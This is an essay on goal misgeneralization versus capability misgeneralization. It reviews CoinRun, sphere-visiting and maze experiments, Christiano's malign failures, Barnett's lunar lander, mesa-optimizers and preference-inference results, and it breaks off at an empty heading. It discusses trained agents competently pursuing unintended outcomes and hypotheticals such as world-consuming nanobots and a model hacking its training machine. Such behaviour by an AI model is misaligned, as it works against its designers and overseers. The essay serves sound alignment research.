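# Describing competent pursuit of unintended outcomes without deciding whether the goal or the capability failed

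## One failure, two diagnoses

Developers usually train modern AI systems rather than writing out by hand what they should do. They let a program attempt a task many times and adjust its internal numbers after each attempt to make whatever scored well more likely. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the program is called an agent. It observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives a reward, a number its designers intend as a measure of success. The rule that turns its observations into actions is its policy. Training shapes the policy only through the situations that come up during training, and nobody directly specifies what the agent will do in others.

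The training distribution is the range of situations a system encounters in training. A situation that differs systematically from that range is out of distribution, and a change to a different range is a distribution shift. Trained systems often do badly after such a shift. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier that learned to recognize cows from pictures taken in Alpine pastures and typically fails on a cow standing on a beach.

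That classifier stops working. A trained system can instead stay skilful after the shift and pursue something its designers did not want. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call the first case capability misgeneralization, in which the policy acts incompetently out of distribution. They call the second goal misgeneralization, in which the policy's behaviour out of distribution "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one".

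An observer often cannot tell which of these has happened, even though the names suggest otherwise. Behaviour depends on goals and capabilities together, so a system that fails to produce some result may not be aiming at it or may be unable to achieve it, and the two can look the same from outside. The experiment that made goal misgeneralization a standard topic in AI safety illustrates this.

### The CoinRun experiment

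CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies. Its only reward comes from touching a coin, which in the standard version is always at the far right. A program generates many different levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable spot.

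The agent still handled the levels well. It generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end, sometimes touching the coin by accident. The team counted a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and a failure of objective if it missed the coin and reached the end. They trained further agents with the coin randomly placed in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the training levels. Failures of objective became rarer as that percentage rose.

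In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the standard agent's training and tested it on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a program that cycles between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. Most coins evidently lie near the path of anything that travels right, and the researchers find it plausible that the trained agent's extra 3.63 points come from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. (Their score differs a good deal from the original one because the two groups used different baselines.) In one recorded level, their agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in plain view behind it.

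In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their results support the same conclusion. Averaged over ten training runs and tested for 1,000 episodes, the agents' rewards were nearly identical whether the coin was visible or invisible, so the agents probably collected coins by accident. Recordings on the accompanying page, *coinrun videos*, show the agent dodging monsters and obstacles as skilfully as before, then running out of time without a reward.

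In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues tested what the agent was heading for by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. Their training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward each situation will lead to and helps to train the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions just short of the wall. So "reach the end of the level" is only a loose description. The policy is better summarised as "move right" and the critic as "be at the wall", although the designers had meant the agent to touch the coin.

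### A wrong goal or a missing ability

Koch and colleagues attribute the result to a wrong goal. In their account, the agent learned a robust ability to avoid obstacles and get through levels but not a robust objective, since "get to the end of the level" describes its behaviour on the test levels better than "go to the coin". This has become the standard reading. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats it almost unchanged, saying that the CoinRun agent learned to go to the end of the level and did not learn to collect the coin.

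On the other reading, the agent may never have learned to find coins at all. To collect a coin that might be anywhere, an agent must recognise the coin apart from its usual surroundings and change course to reach it, turning back if necessary. Standard CoinRun requires neither skill, because the coin is always at the end wall and running right always leads to it. Similarly, a delivery driver who knows one route by heart but cannot read a map might drive that route well even when the parcel is meant for a new address. This would not show that he preferred the old address.

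Koch and colleagues anticipate part of this. They grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin rather than the end of the level when the two were indistinguishable in training, but they answer that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. Their answer reasonably explains why training did not convey the designers' intention, but leaves open what the agent learned.

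The follow-up tests do not settle the question either. If the agent behaves the same when the coin is invisible, it may see coins and give them no weight, or it may not register them. The critic's estimates over 950 images showed no discernible effect of the coin's presence, which is open to the same two explanations. In maps of which pixels influenced the critic, the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin, though the authors allow that the coin may still matter somewhat. Training with coins in varied places makes the failure rarer, but it gives the agent both practice in recognising coins and a reason to head for them, so the improvement does not show which was missing.

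The two-bin count cannot help decide between the diagnoses, because it records every agent that goes past the coin and reaches the end as a failure of objective, whatever the cause.

### The clause about ability

One way out is to define the terms more strictly. Koch and colleagues speak of an objective failure (the later version adopts the name goal misgeneralization) when an agent earns little reward after the shift, and the reason is that it still acts with skill but "appears to optimize a different objective". The objective it appears to optimize is its behavioural objective. Armstrong and colleagues write the idea out formally. Let R be the intended reward, let R′ be some other reward, and write π(R) for the policy that earns the most R. An agent with policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if some R′ exists such that:

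- on the training environments, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R);
- on the test environments, π ≈ π(R′), while π(R′) differs from π(R).

In words, the agent behaves like a maximiser of R′ everywhere, which coincides with maximising R only in training. The later version of the original paper adds a statistical test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, to exclude agents that act aimlessly. Neither the formula nor the test addresses whether the agent could have pursued R in the new environment.

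To add that condition, Shah and colleagues first define two terms. A model is *capable of* a task X in a setting Y if it "can be quickly tuned to perform task X well" there, for example with a better prompt or a little extra training. "Quickly" means relative to learning X from scratch. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* to perform X in Y if "its behaviour in setting Y can be viewed as solving X", meaning that it performs X well there with no further tuning. Such a goal need not correspond to anything inside the model, and several goals may fit the same behaviour.

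Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, a model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Shah and colleagues point out that the earlier definition does not require the model to have these capabilities. Where a model could not pursue the intended goal, they write, "we would call this a capability generalization failure".

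In one toy example, an assistant's goal and capabilities are easy to tell apart. The assistant books flights for Alice by scoring each one on cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night, with a weight for each feature. Alice dislikes all three, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns the weights 1, −5 and 2, which explain her past bookings just as well, and on the next search it picks an expensive night flight, the worst available for her. If tuning means changing the weights, the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because some setting of the weights selects it. It can't choose the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for them. The weights encode its goal and the features determine its capabilities, and both can be inspected.

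A neural network that plays CoinRun from pixels has no such division, and the same agent can be classified differently under the two definitions. Suppose the network detects the coin wherever it lies, and a little extra training would make the agent go after it. Then the agent is capable of the intended goal, and its behaviour is goal misgeneralization under both definitions. Now suppose the network's image processing discards the coin as irrelevant, so that teaching the agent to find coins would take about as long as training it from scratch. The agent still runs right, clears every obstacle and passes the coin. This is still goal misgeneralization under the earlier definition, but it is a capability failure under that of Shah and colleagues. Recordings of the agent on the test levels could be identical in the two cases.

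Their replication does not include the tuning test that would decide which supposition is true of the real agent, but they still list CoinRun as goal misgeneralization. The closest thing to such a test comes from Armstrong and colleagues. They used an algorithm that infers candidate rewards from unlabelled images of the test levels, and one bit of human feedback to choose between two candidates. They then trained their agent on the test levels for 100,000 steps, a two-thousandth of the original training. It collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, and it turned back for the coin in the situation where the standard agent jumps at the wall. This is only weak evidence that the ability was within easy reach, because the paper has no comparison with an agent trained from scratch on the test levels, the agent still missed well over a quarter of the coins, and the algorithm is a proprietary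 product of a company where Armstrong works.

Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, which they call provisional, also relies on the word "quickly" without setting a threshold. If an agent needed a tenth of the original training to learn to fetch coins, one reader would count it as capable and another would not, so the diagnosis would depend on what each considers quick.

### The sphere-visiting agent

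The extreme cases are easier to diagnose. The conference slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, illustrate a capability failure on CoinRun itself by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between capability and goal failures most vividly, with an agent that another team built to study learning by imitation. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for a wrong one. In training, a partner program often visits the spheres in the right order, then drops out partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order. The designers did not reward it for following as such, although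 they added a training signal for predicting where the partner was.

When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. They call this capability misgeneralization. When they leave the view alone and replace the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully follows it around the obstacles and accumulates negative reward. They call this goal misgeneralization, with "imitate the demonstration" as the unintended goal. An agent that stands still or wanders at random usually scores 0 or 1, while the one that follows the anti-expert scores far worse than a random policy.

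Almost anyone would describe these two failures differently, but it is less clear whether the second passes the authors' own test. The agent observes its past rewards, so they note that it could in principle easily realise it is visiting the wrong spheres. It may still be unable to act on that information. The intended behaviour is to notice the penalty, leave the partner and work out the order by exploration. The two capabilities they list for this agent are traversing the environment and imitating another agent, and neither amounts to that. A defender could reply that the partner was sometimes absent in training, so the agent had some occasion to find the order alone. However, it had no occasion to do so with a misleading partner present. The penalty is the same whether the goal or the capability failed, but tuning could distinguish them. If a short bout of tuning would teach the agent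 to abandon a misleading partner, the goal went wrong. If not, an ability was missing.

### Newer agents

These experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used small game-playing agents. Later work with similar agents finds the same pattern more systematically. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, some on one target and some on two in succession. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which it reached first. Training had not required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. Yet Brown and Young could fit a single score to each object for each agent, and in 89.73 percent of pairings held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach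 more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and targets from the first stage of training still influenced choices after the second.

So competent, orderly behaviour toward unintended things is not limited to one platform game. But the old ambiguity remains. Brown and Young link the influence of shape to known biases in how this type of network processes images, so a "preference" for crosses over black objects may partly reflect which features the network detects most easily.

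Other recent papers settle the diagnosis by convention. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests agents on levels where the intended goal and a stand-in for it require different behavior, such as mazes where the cheese is no longer in the corner. It counts low scores on these levels as goal misgeneralization, and supports this by showing that the agents are still skilled enough to pursue the stand-in. That is good evidence that the agents can reach corners, but the clause that Shah and colleagues added concerns their skill at reaching the cheese.

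*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies the label in a case study where it is even more doubtful. The agent trained in a gridworld where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, and it did not learn to reach a goal wherever it was. By the criteria of Koch and colleagues, training with so little variety tends to produce memorised action sequences, and their failure under distribution shift is a capability failure.

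### What the danger depends on

Researchers care about the label because they take one kind of failure to be worse. Koch and colleagues argue that an incompetent system can cause accidents and little more, as when a self-driving car fails to brake, whereas a system that capably pursues the wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly by the designers' standards and grows more dangerous as it grows more capable. The argument depends on the skill the system retains and the outcome that skill produces. The sphere-visiting agent lost more than a motionless one would have, and the loss did not depend on whether it was trying to imitate or had never learned to do without a guide.

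That suggests describing the hazard by those features alone, as early writers did with the term "malign generalization". The diagnosis would still matter for choosing a repair. But can we say precisely what makes such a system dangerous, in terms acceptable both to someone who thinks it has the wrong goal and to someone who thinks it lacks an ability?

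## Formulations that leave the diagnosis open

Since at least 2018, alignment researchers have tried to describe this hazard without fully diagnosing it, mostly in forum posts and comments. Their proposals drop different assumptions, and some that sound neutral still refer to a goal.

### Malign and benign failures

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguished two ways in which a trained system can fail in a new situation. He called a failure benign if the system does not know how to handle the situation and performs poorly. Such a system may behave erratically, or an outside attacker may exploit it. He called a failure malign if the system still behaves competently but applies its intelligence "in the service of an unintended goal". Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case. Malign failures worried him more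 because they would systematically favour whatever AI systems tend to pursue when they fail, at the expense of human values.

Christiano assumed nothing here about a system's inner workings, but he took a side in the kind of dispute that CoinRun later provoked, since his malign failure has a goal behind it. One of his own examples does not fit the definition neatly. Suppose engineers build a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search will find a strategy that conflicts with what the person really wants. The system then competently pursues the wrong thing because of a small prediction error, which is a shortfall in ability. Christiano accepted that the line between malign and benign is not always crisp. He hoped to sharpen it by building systems that aim to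 stay open to correction instead of aiming for the best possible result.

He also claimed that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's numbers, can make a system intelligent only through what the system does in training. A malign failure must therefore use machinery that already ran in training, under different conditions that cause it to behave badly. The forum question *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* recast this as the conjecture that a system too far from its training to be aligned will not act intelligently either. The questioner was unsure, and wondered whether an agent trained to fight for one army might defect to another and keep its fighting skills. In a reply, someone who appears to be Christiano rejects the conjecture, arguing that machinery that works out of distribution must have worked in training too, but need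 not aim at the same goal afterwards, or at any goal related to the training. So the claim explains why skill might survive a shift but leaves open what the skill will bring about.

Hjalmar Wijk's *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment* (2019) keeps Christiano's terms "benign" and "malign" failure but defines them without reference to agency, goals or optimization. It describes training as a search that draws models at random from a large space, some more readily than others, until one passes a test. The test can cover only a small fraction of the situations in which people will use the model. In the rest, a benign failure is essentially random or stupid behaviour that has little unexpected effect on the world, while a malign failure is competent generalization of a kind nobody wanted, with unexpected and potentially catastrophic effects.

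Wijk can use this picture to say when to expect each kind of failure without mentioning what a model wants. If there is no test, the search returns a model that acts at random. If the test is very demanding but covers only a few cases, and the search has no bias toward simple models, it returns a model that has merely fitted those cases. If the test covers only a limited task, the search can return a model that does the task well and fails harmlessly elsewhere. Wijk placed the working systems of his day in this last group. All these failures are benign. Malign failures become a risk when the tests demand good performance on more and more general tasks, because whatever favours the broad competence people want also favours broad competence of the wrong sort.

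Wijk describes a robot for cleaning up garbage dumps, an example he calls contrived. Its makers run simulations until they find a design that clears all the garbage, then release it at a real dump. It clears the garbage by building self-replicating, garbage-eating nanobots, which go on to consume the earth. The robot knows only how to build these nanobots from materials found in a dump. One observer could say that its goal is to consume matter, and another that it lacks the ability to make nanobots that stop, but neither statement would add much to this description of what happened.

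At the end of his post, Wijk returns to agency as an empirical hypothesis. If the search favours simple models and the test is general enough, many of the models that pass may internally implement expected-utility maximization, choosing actions by how well their likely results score on some scale of value. Studying goals would then be justified, and Wijk thinks this would be good because such models would be easier to understand. He also sees reasons to doubt the hypothesis and would not want human safety to depend on it.

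### Malign generalization as the general case

The assumptions Wijk set aside had recently become influential. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is misaligned if its objective differs from the one used to train it.

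In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (December 2019), Matthew Barnett argued that the term covers only some of the systems worth worrying about. Humans are supposed to be the prototypical mesa-optimizers, produced by evolution, yet most of what they do involves no explicit search against an explicit objective. Barnett's other counterexample is a small network trained to collect keys and open chests in a maze. Going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning the reward, so the network may learn to follow a wall until it sees a key and then move toward it. Following this simple rule, it would also go after keys in the wrong circumstances.

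He proposed the term "malign generalization" instead, which he credited to Wijk. It occurs when a system trained on an objective X does Y in deployment, "where Y is so bad that we'd prefer the system to fail completely". Under this definition, misaligned mesa-optimizers are a special case, possibly one especially prone to the problem.

Barnett presents this as a restatement of the familiar worry that capabilities carry over to new situations when alignment does not. Taken literally, it is a different condition, because it compares what happened with a complete failure and doesn't mention competence. The sphere-visiting agent with the misleading partner meets it, since standing still would have earned a higher reward. The CoinRun agent does not, because running past the coin and getting stuck at the first obstacle both earn nothing, so its designers have no reason to prefer that it get stuck.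 A definition based only on harm therefore misses cases like CoinRun, where the agent acts skillfully and misses the intended result but does no harm.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. Barnett conceded that he had not argued the point adequately. For the moment, he offered a logical argument that if humans are dangerous but are not mesa-optimizers, then danger does not require a mesa-optimizer. He gave about a 50 percent chance that he would write up detailed examples.

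### The red-seeking lunar lander

In January 2020, Barnett published a thought experiment based on Lunar Lander, a standard practice environment in which an agent fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down on a landing pad. His only change is that the landing pad is always red in training, and the agent can see the colour. But the pad is defined by its position between two flags. The agent gets the usual reward for landing on the pad.

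Red ground and flagged ground coincide throughout training, so the agent may learn to steer by the colour. Barnett writes its policy as a loop with three rules:

- if the red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 percent and the right at 50;
- if it is to the right, run the left at 50 percent and the right at 45;
- if it is directly below, run both at 35 percent.

This loop doesn't compare plans or score outcomes. When the craft arrives at a site with a blue landing pad and a red crater, the rules steer it competently into the crater.

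Barnett noticed that he had called this case catastrophic even though the craft lands safely, so he added a variant in which a lunar vehicle veers into the red crater instead of sitting still and waiting for instructions. This variant fits his definition because sitting still would have been better.

Barnett calls it an anthropomorphism to say that the agent was mistaken about where the landing pad was, since it located the red ground and people just did not want it to go there. He adds that one can equally well model the agent as having a goal contrary to ours. Both descriptions fit the agent's three rules. Because the agent consists only of those rules, nothing about it makes one description right and the other wrong.

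He concludes from this that calling the lander's failure a "mistake" does not guarantee that the lander will improve on learning more, as an honestly mistaken person usually does, because the failure does not come from a purely factual error. The loop contains no rule that a discovery about flags could change. The two descriptions might lead to different expectations for a more elaborate system that could revise its view of what a landing pad is, so their equivalence may hold only for simple agents like this one.

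To extend the example to stronger systems, Barnett keeps the outer loop and replaces the thruster settings with complicated subroutines, such as one that proves a theorem or computes the fastest route to Paris. Some of these may search internally, but the outer loop can still pick the wrong one for the situation, and that failure would not come from a misaligned search. Evan Hubinger replied that such a system is just an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation. He also thought, though he was unsure, that skill robust enough to pose a serious risk would still need optimization. The lander example therefore shows only that a system can travel competently to an unintended place without search, which is less than Barnett wanted. It leaves open whether a system could become very dangerous without search.

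### The generalization-focused approach

Members of the CoinRun team opened a discussion of terminology alongside their results in June 2021, contrasting two ways of framing the problem. The objective-focused approach, which they trace to Hubinger and colleagues, divides the work into specifying the right objective and ensuring that the trained system pursues it. The generalization-focused approach, which they credit to Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, starts with how a model will behave out of distribution. Talking about the model's goals may help predict this, but people ultimately care about whether the behaviour is acceptable.

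On the objective-focused view, a training objective is good if a model that optimized it perfectly in every situation would be aligned. On the generalization-focused view, it only has to produce the wanted behaviour on the training distribution. The argument for this weaker standard is that the scores an objective would have given outside training don't affect the model that training produces. Two models with the same record in training can behave differently afterwards, and the objective provides no way to select between them. Two problems remain, which Shah calls "strong performance in normal situations" and "acceptable behavior in all situations".

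He strongly preferred this framing, and noted that his agreement was not independent evidence, since the description came from his own talks and comments.

The team's argument against cleanly dividing goal from capability concerns the behavioural objective, which a perfect method would infer from everything the system does. If the method assumes the behaviour is optimal, the objective it recovers only re-encodes that behaviour, so the system can never fall short of it and every failure counts as a failure of objective. This is a form of the objection that every system optimizes something. If the method allows for errors, somebody has to decide which oddities are errors and which are strange preferences, and the CoinRun agent's indifference to the coin could be classed as either. If the method has only the training behaviour to work from, many objectives fit it equally well but imply different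 behaviour in the next situation.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that failures lie on a spectrum, from cases where capabilities do not generalize to cases where the "objective" does not. The boundary is ill-defined, but the paper considers the ends different enough for the distinction to be meaningful. It grants that the agents in its own experiment "failed to learn the general capability of pursuing the coin", but still finds it more natural to say that they learned the wrong objective.

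The team's concession that the capability reading is true but incomplete matters more than its verdict. But a spectrum describes the case poorly, because it implies that a failure closer to the "objective" end is further from the "capability" end. An agent could have a strong tendency to run right and also no skill at finding coins, and the two could vary independently. No one offers a measure for placing a given failure on the spectrum, either. The spectrum claim is better read as a refusal to force borderline cases into two categories than as a scale.

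*Re-Define Intent Alignment?* responds to the same contrast in the opposite way. It proposes to measure capability by how robustly a system pursues its inner objective, whereas the 2021 definitions used the behavioural objective. That would give the distinction a firmer basis, but it requires assuming that the system has an inner objective, and the post acknowledges that the resulting concept is narrower.

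### Levels of commitment

The comments on Barnett's 2019 post contain the clearest account of how much theory each description carries. Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, separated two claims that talk of mesa-optimizers runs together. One is that trained agents are well described as optimizers, which he was happy to drop. The other is that a system's own goals, however one describes them, generally differ from the reward that shaped it. He wanted to keep that one, and pointed out that malign generalization by itself "makes no reference to goals". (He thought that speaking only in such terms would be too limiting.)

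His question was what it would mean to "retreat to malign generalisation". Barnett attributes the phrase to Shah, so the answer, which distinguishes three levels, is almost certainly Shah's:

- At the most general level, the system generalizes malignly in some arbitrary bad way.
- At the middle level, it does so in a way that makes it sensible to call the system goal-directed, and its goal differs from the one used in training. The goal here is one that an observer ascribes by taking the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.
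- At the most specific level, the system contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function.

The commenter worries about the middle level and thinks the mesa-optimizer paper mostly leaves readers worried about the most specific one. Ideally, people would test a proposed solution against the most general level. It would probably fail there, but failing need not rule it out. Mikulik replied that they basically agreed.

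The middle level does not require inner search or anything inside the machine that corresponds to the goal. But it is not neutral about whether the goal or the capability failed. Someone who thinks the CoinRun agent never learned to find coins can accept that it generalized badly but reject the claim that its goal differed from the intended one. Only the most general level is acceptable to both sides, and its phrase "some arbitrary bad way" is too vague to help design a test.

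Systems can also fall between levels, so even the most specific level has to allow for degrees. Another commenter imagined three prisoners. Alice devotes every waking moment to escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans anything. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on a breakout. Bob's psychology resembles Carol's, but a prison architect should treat him like Alice, because either of them could arrange for every layer of security to fail at once. The commenter concluded that explicit optimization for a bad goal matters if it explains an appreciable part of a system's behaviour, even if it doesn't explain all of it.

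### A formulation in four clauses

A statement acceptable to both sides needs more content than "generalizes in some bad way" and less than "has a different goal". The proposals supply the parts for one. A trained system displays the dangerous pattern if it is:

1. skilled: it still does difficult things well;
2. directed at an outcome: what it does brings about one particular result, efficiently and from varied starting points;
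3. unintended in its result: the outcome is not the one its designers wanted;
4. persistent out of distribution: it goes on bringing about that same outcome in situations that differ systematically from training.

Christiano's and Wijk's definitions both include skill. The second clause replaces Christiano's "goal" with something an observer can look for in behaviour. All the proposals include some version of the third clause, and the fourth makes explicit what they say about deployment and new situations.

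The red-seeking lander and the CoinRun agent meet all four clauses. The classifier that fails on a cow at the beach and the sphere-visiting agent with its view upside down do not, because they are no longer skilled. One commenter on the lander mentioned that behaviour that normally helps an ant colony search can, in an odd corner case, send the ants into a death spiral. Barnett's definition would plausibly cover this, because the ants would have done better not to move at all. The four clauses exclude it, although it is lethal, because the circling does not lead to an outcome that the ants would reach from varied starting points.

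The formulation does not require harm, so it covers CoinRun, which matters because much of the experimental evidence comes from harmless games. But fitting the formulation is not enough to show that a system is dangerous. That also requires premises about how much the system can do and how bad the outcome is.

Because the fourth clause concerns behaviour after a shift, it may also exclude harm that happens before deployment. A commenter on the 2021 discussion asked how the generalization-focused approach would classify a model that hacks the computer it is training on and begins doing catastrophic things over the internet. It can also be hard to tell whether a shift has happened. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's claim suggested shutting a factory robot down whenever its inputs no longer resemble its training data. A reply pointed out that a new machine with AI features could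 look familiar enough to pass such a check and still call for behaviour the robot never learned.

The table shows which questions each formulation leaves open.

| Formulation | Does the system search internally? | Does it contain a goal? | Did the goal or the capability fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mesa-optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Goal |
| Malign failure (Christiano) | Open | Open | Goal, with borderline cases |
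| Malign failure (Wijk) | Open | Open | Open |
| Malign generalization (Barnett) | Open | Open | Open |
| Middle level of commitment | Open | Open; an observer ascribes it | Goal |
| Generalization-focused approach | Open | Open | A matter of degree |
| Four clauses | Open | Open | Open |

### Whose intention counts

"Unintended" is the only word in the four clauses that refers to a state of mind, and it refers to people's intentions, so using it does not prejudge what the system wants. The word has long been used in the field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". This definition leaves it unclear who must have intended what.

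The clause about intention has to refer to what the designers wanted, which the training reward captures only imperfectly. Mikulik uses the reward as the standard when he speaks of outcomes that are arbitrarily bad according to the reward. That standard can be checked, and it gives the right answer for the lander, whose reward is for landing on the real pad. It fails for Wijk's garbage robot, because the makers selected for clearing all the garbage and the robot did clear it all, so the standard counts the outcome as a success even though the world ended.

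A system may skilfully pursue a result that its designers did not intend but a user or outsider did, as when an attacker takes control of it. Christiano counted service to an external attacker as benign, because it creates an opening for conflict without systematically working against human values. The four clauses mostly give the same result, but for a different reason. Such a system serves whoever controls it, so the outcome changes with the attacker and the system does not persistently pursue any one outcome. If a single attacker kept control across many situations, the system would satisfy the clauses, but Christiano's term would not apply.

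The harder case is a situation about which the designers had no view. Real designers have only a few general purposes and some reactions to examples. To make the problem easier to state, some theorists avoid this difficulty by assuming that designers also have an intention function i, an idealized measure that gives every possible state s of the environment a number for how well it matches what they intend. If u is the utility function the designers wrote, the ideal is u(s) = i(s) for every state, and misalignment appears as a state where u is high and i is extremely low.

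A general purpose is often enough to show that an outcome is unintended. The lander's designers had not considered red craters, but they wanted it to land on the pad, so landing in a red crater instead is unintended. Similarly, the agent in CoinRun is meant to touch the coin, so running past it is unintended. But that purpose does not determine what the agent should do after passing through a permeable end wall.

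In some cases the designers had no relevant purpose. Brown and Young gave their maze agents pairs of objects to choose between. In most pairs, neither object had been a target in training, and nobody had intended the agent to prefer either. The agents still chose consistently. If "unintended" means "not positively intended", the clause covers nearly everything a system does in a new situation. A more useful definition requires the behaviour to conflict with a purpose the designers held before they saw it. The maze agents' preferences may be skilled, directed and persistent, but by that definition they are neither intended nor unintended, so the third clause should be marked "undetermined".

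Designers can still judge an outcome after the fact. Barnett's test compares the outcome with a complete failure, and "acceptable" in the generalization-focused approach works in a similar way. Neither requires designers to have had a view of the situation beforehand, so both can identify a disaster that nobody had imagined. But a judge who misunderstands what happened may reach the wrong verdict. Christiano's own plan for preventing malign failures relies on an overseer who can recognise one from a system's input and output. He hoped the overseer would be significantly smarter than the model under training, and he allowed that recognising such failures might first require solving the separate problem of how an overseer can know enough about what the model is doing.

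## Defining skilled pursuit of an outcome without attributing a goal

Two of the four clauses could easily reintroduce goals. Skill normally means being good at something one is trying to do, and "directed at an outcome" can sound like "aiming at it". If those terms can't be defined without goals, someone who thinks the CoinRun agent merely lacks an ability has no reason to accept the formulation.

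### An objective for every system

The usual way to infer a behavioural objective is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Evan Hubinger assumes perfect inverse reinforcement learning with unlimited data. An agent is capability robust if it performs well on the resulting objective out of distribution. It is objective robust if pursuing that objective flawlessly would be acceptable by the standard of the training reward.

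Taken literally, these definitions run into the CoinRun team's objection that no system can fail at its own objective, since one can always write down a reward that equals 1 when the system does what it does and 0 otherwise. Hubinger and his co-authors had conceded in 2019 that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in this sense, to behave like a bottle cap, and that knowing this is useless. By the same reasoning, the sphere-visiting agent with its view upside down would be achieving its objective perfectly when it gets stuck.

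Hubinger avoids this by referring to what an agent would do if it never made "mistakes", a word he uses mainly in its intuitive sense. A reviewer of the post tested that sense with the example of an AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. Her objective is good, so the disaster should count as a failure of capability, but the reviewer could not say how she fell short of Hubinger's standard for capability.

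### Error or preference

If a system can make mistakes, an observer has to infer both its goal and how well it pursues that goal from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) analysed this problem for people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person's reasoning, including biases and lapses, as a planner p, a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

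Their basic result is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p ignore the reward and always return π. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. More observation would not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

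- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.

The pair with the reward of 1 uses the bottle cap's objective again. Every sensible pair also has a mirror image that is about as simple, with both the reward and the planner reversed. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who competently pursues R from someone who wants the opposite and gets everything wrong.

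Program length varies with the programming language, so the results that rely on it hold only for languages that are reasonable in a sense the paper defines. The paper also conjectures, with qualitative support, that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account would have to include, for example, the exact strength of each bias for each kind of purchase. The basic result depends on neither the choice of language nor this conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers preferences must add "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable reward or planner, which no observation can supply. People can agree about each other's mistakes because they share such assumptions.

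The proof is not specific to humans, so it also applies to the dispute over CoinRun. One side proposes the reward "go right" and a capable planner, and the other proposes the reward "touch the coin" and a planner that cannot find coins. Both pairs produce the same policy, so we could not tell them apart from any recording of the agent. The tuning test that Shah and colleagues proposed avoids this problem because it modifies the system and measures how quickly the behaviour changes, and the policy does not contain that information.

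An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide whether the goal or the capability failed. Their agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and used up one key per chest. Its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it then spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in an inventory in the corner of the screen. An observer could call this either an error by an agent that wants keys or the correct behaviour of an agent that wants anything shaped like a key.

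A neutral definition must not divide the causes of behaviour into aims and errors. It can still specify which outcome the behaviour brings about and how reliably, as several proposals roughly do.

### Agents and devices

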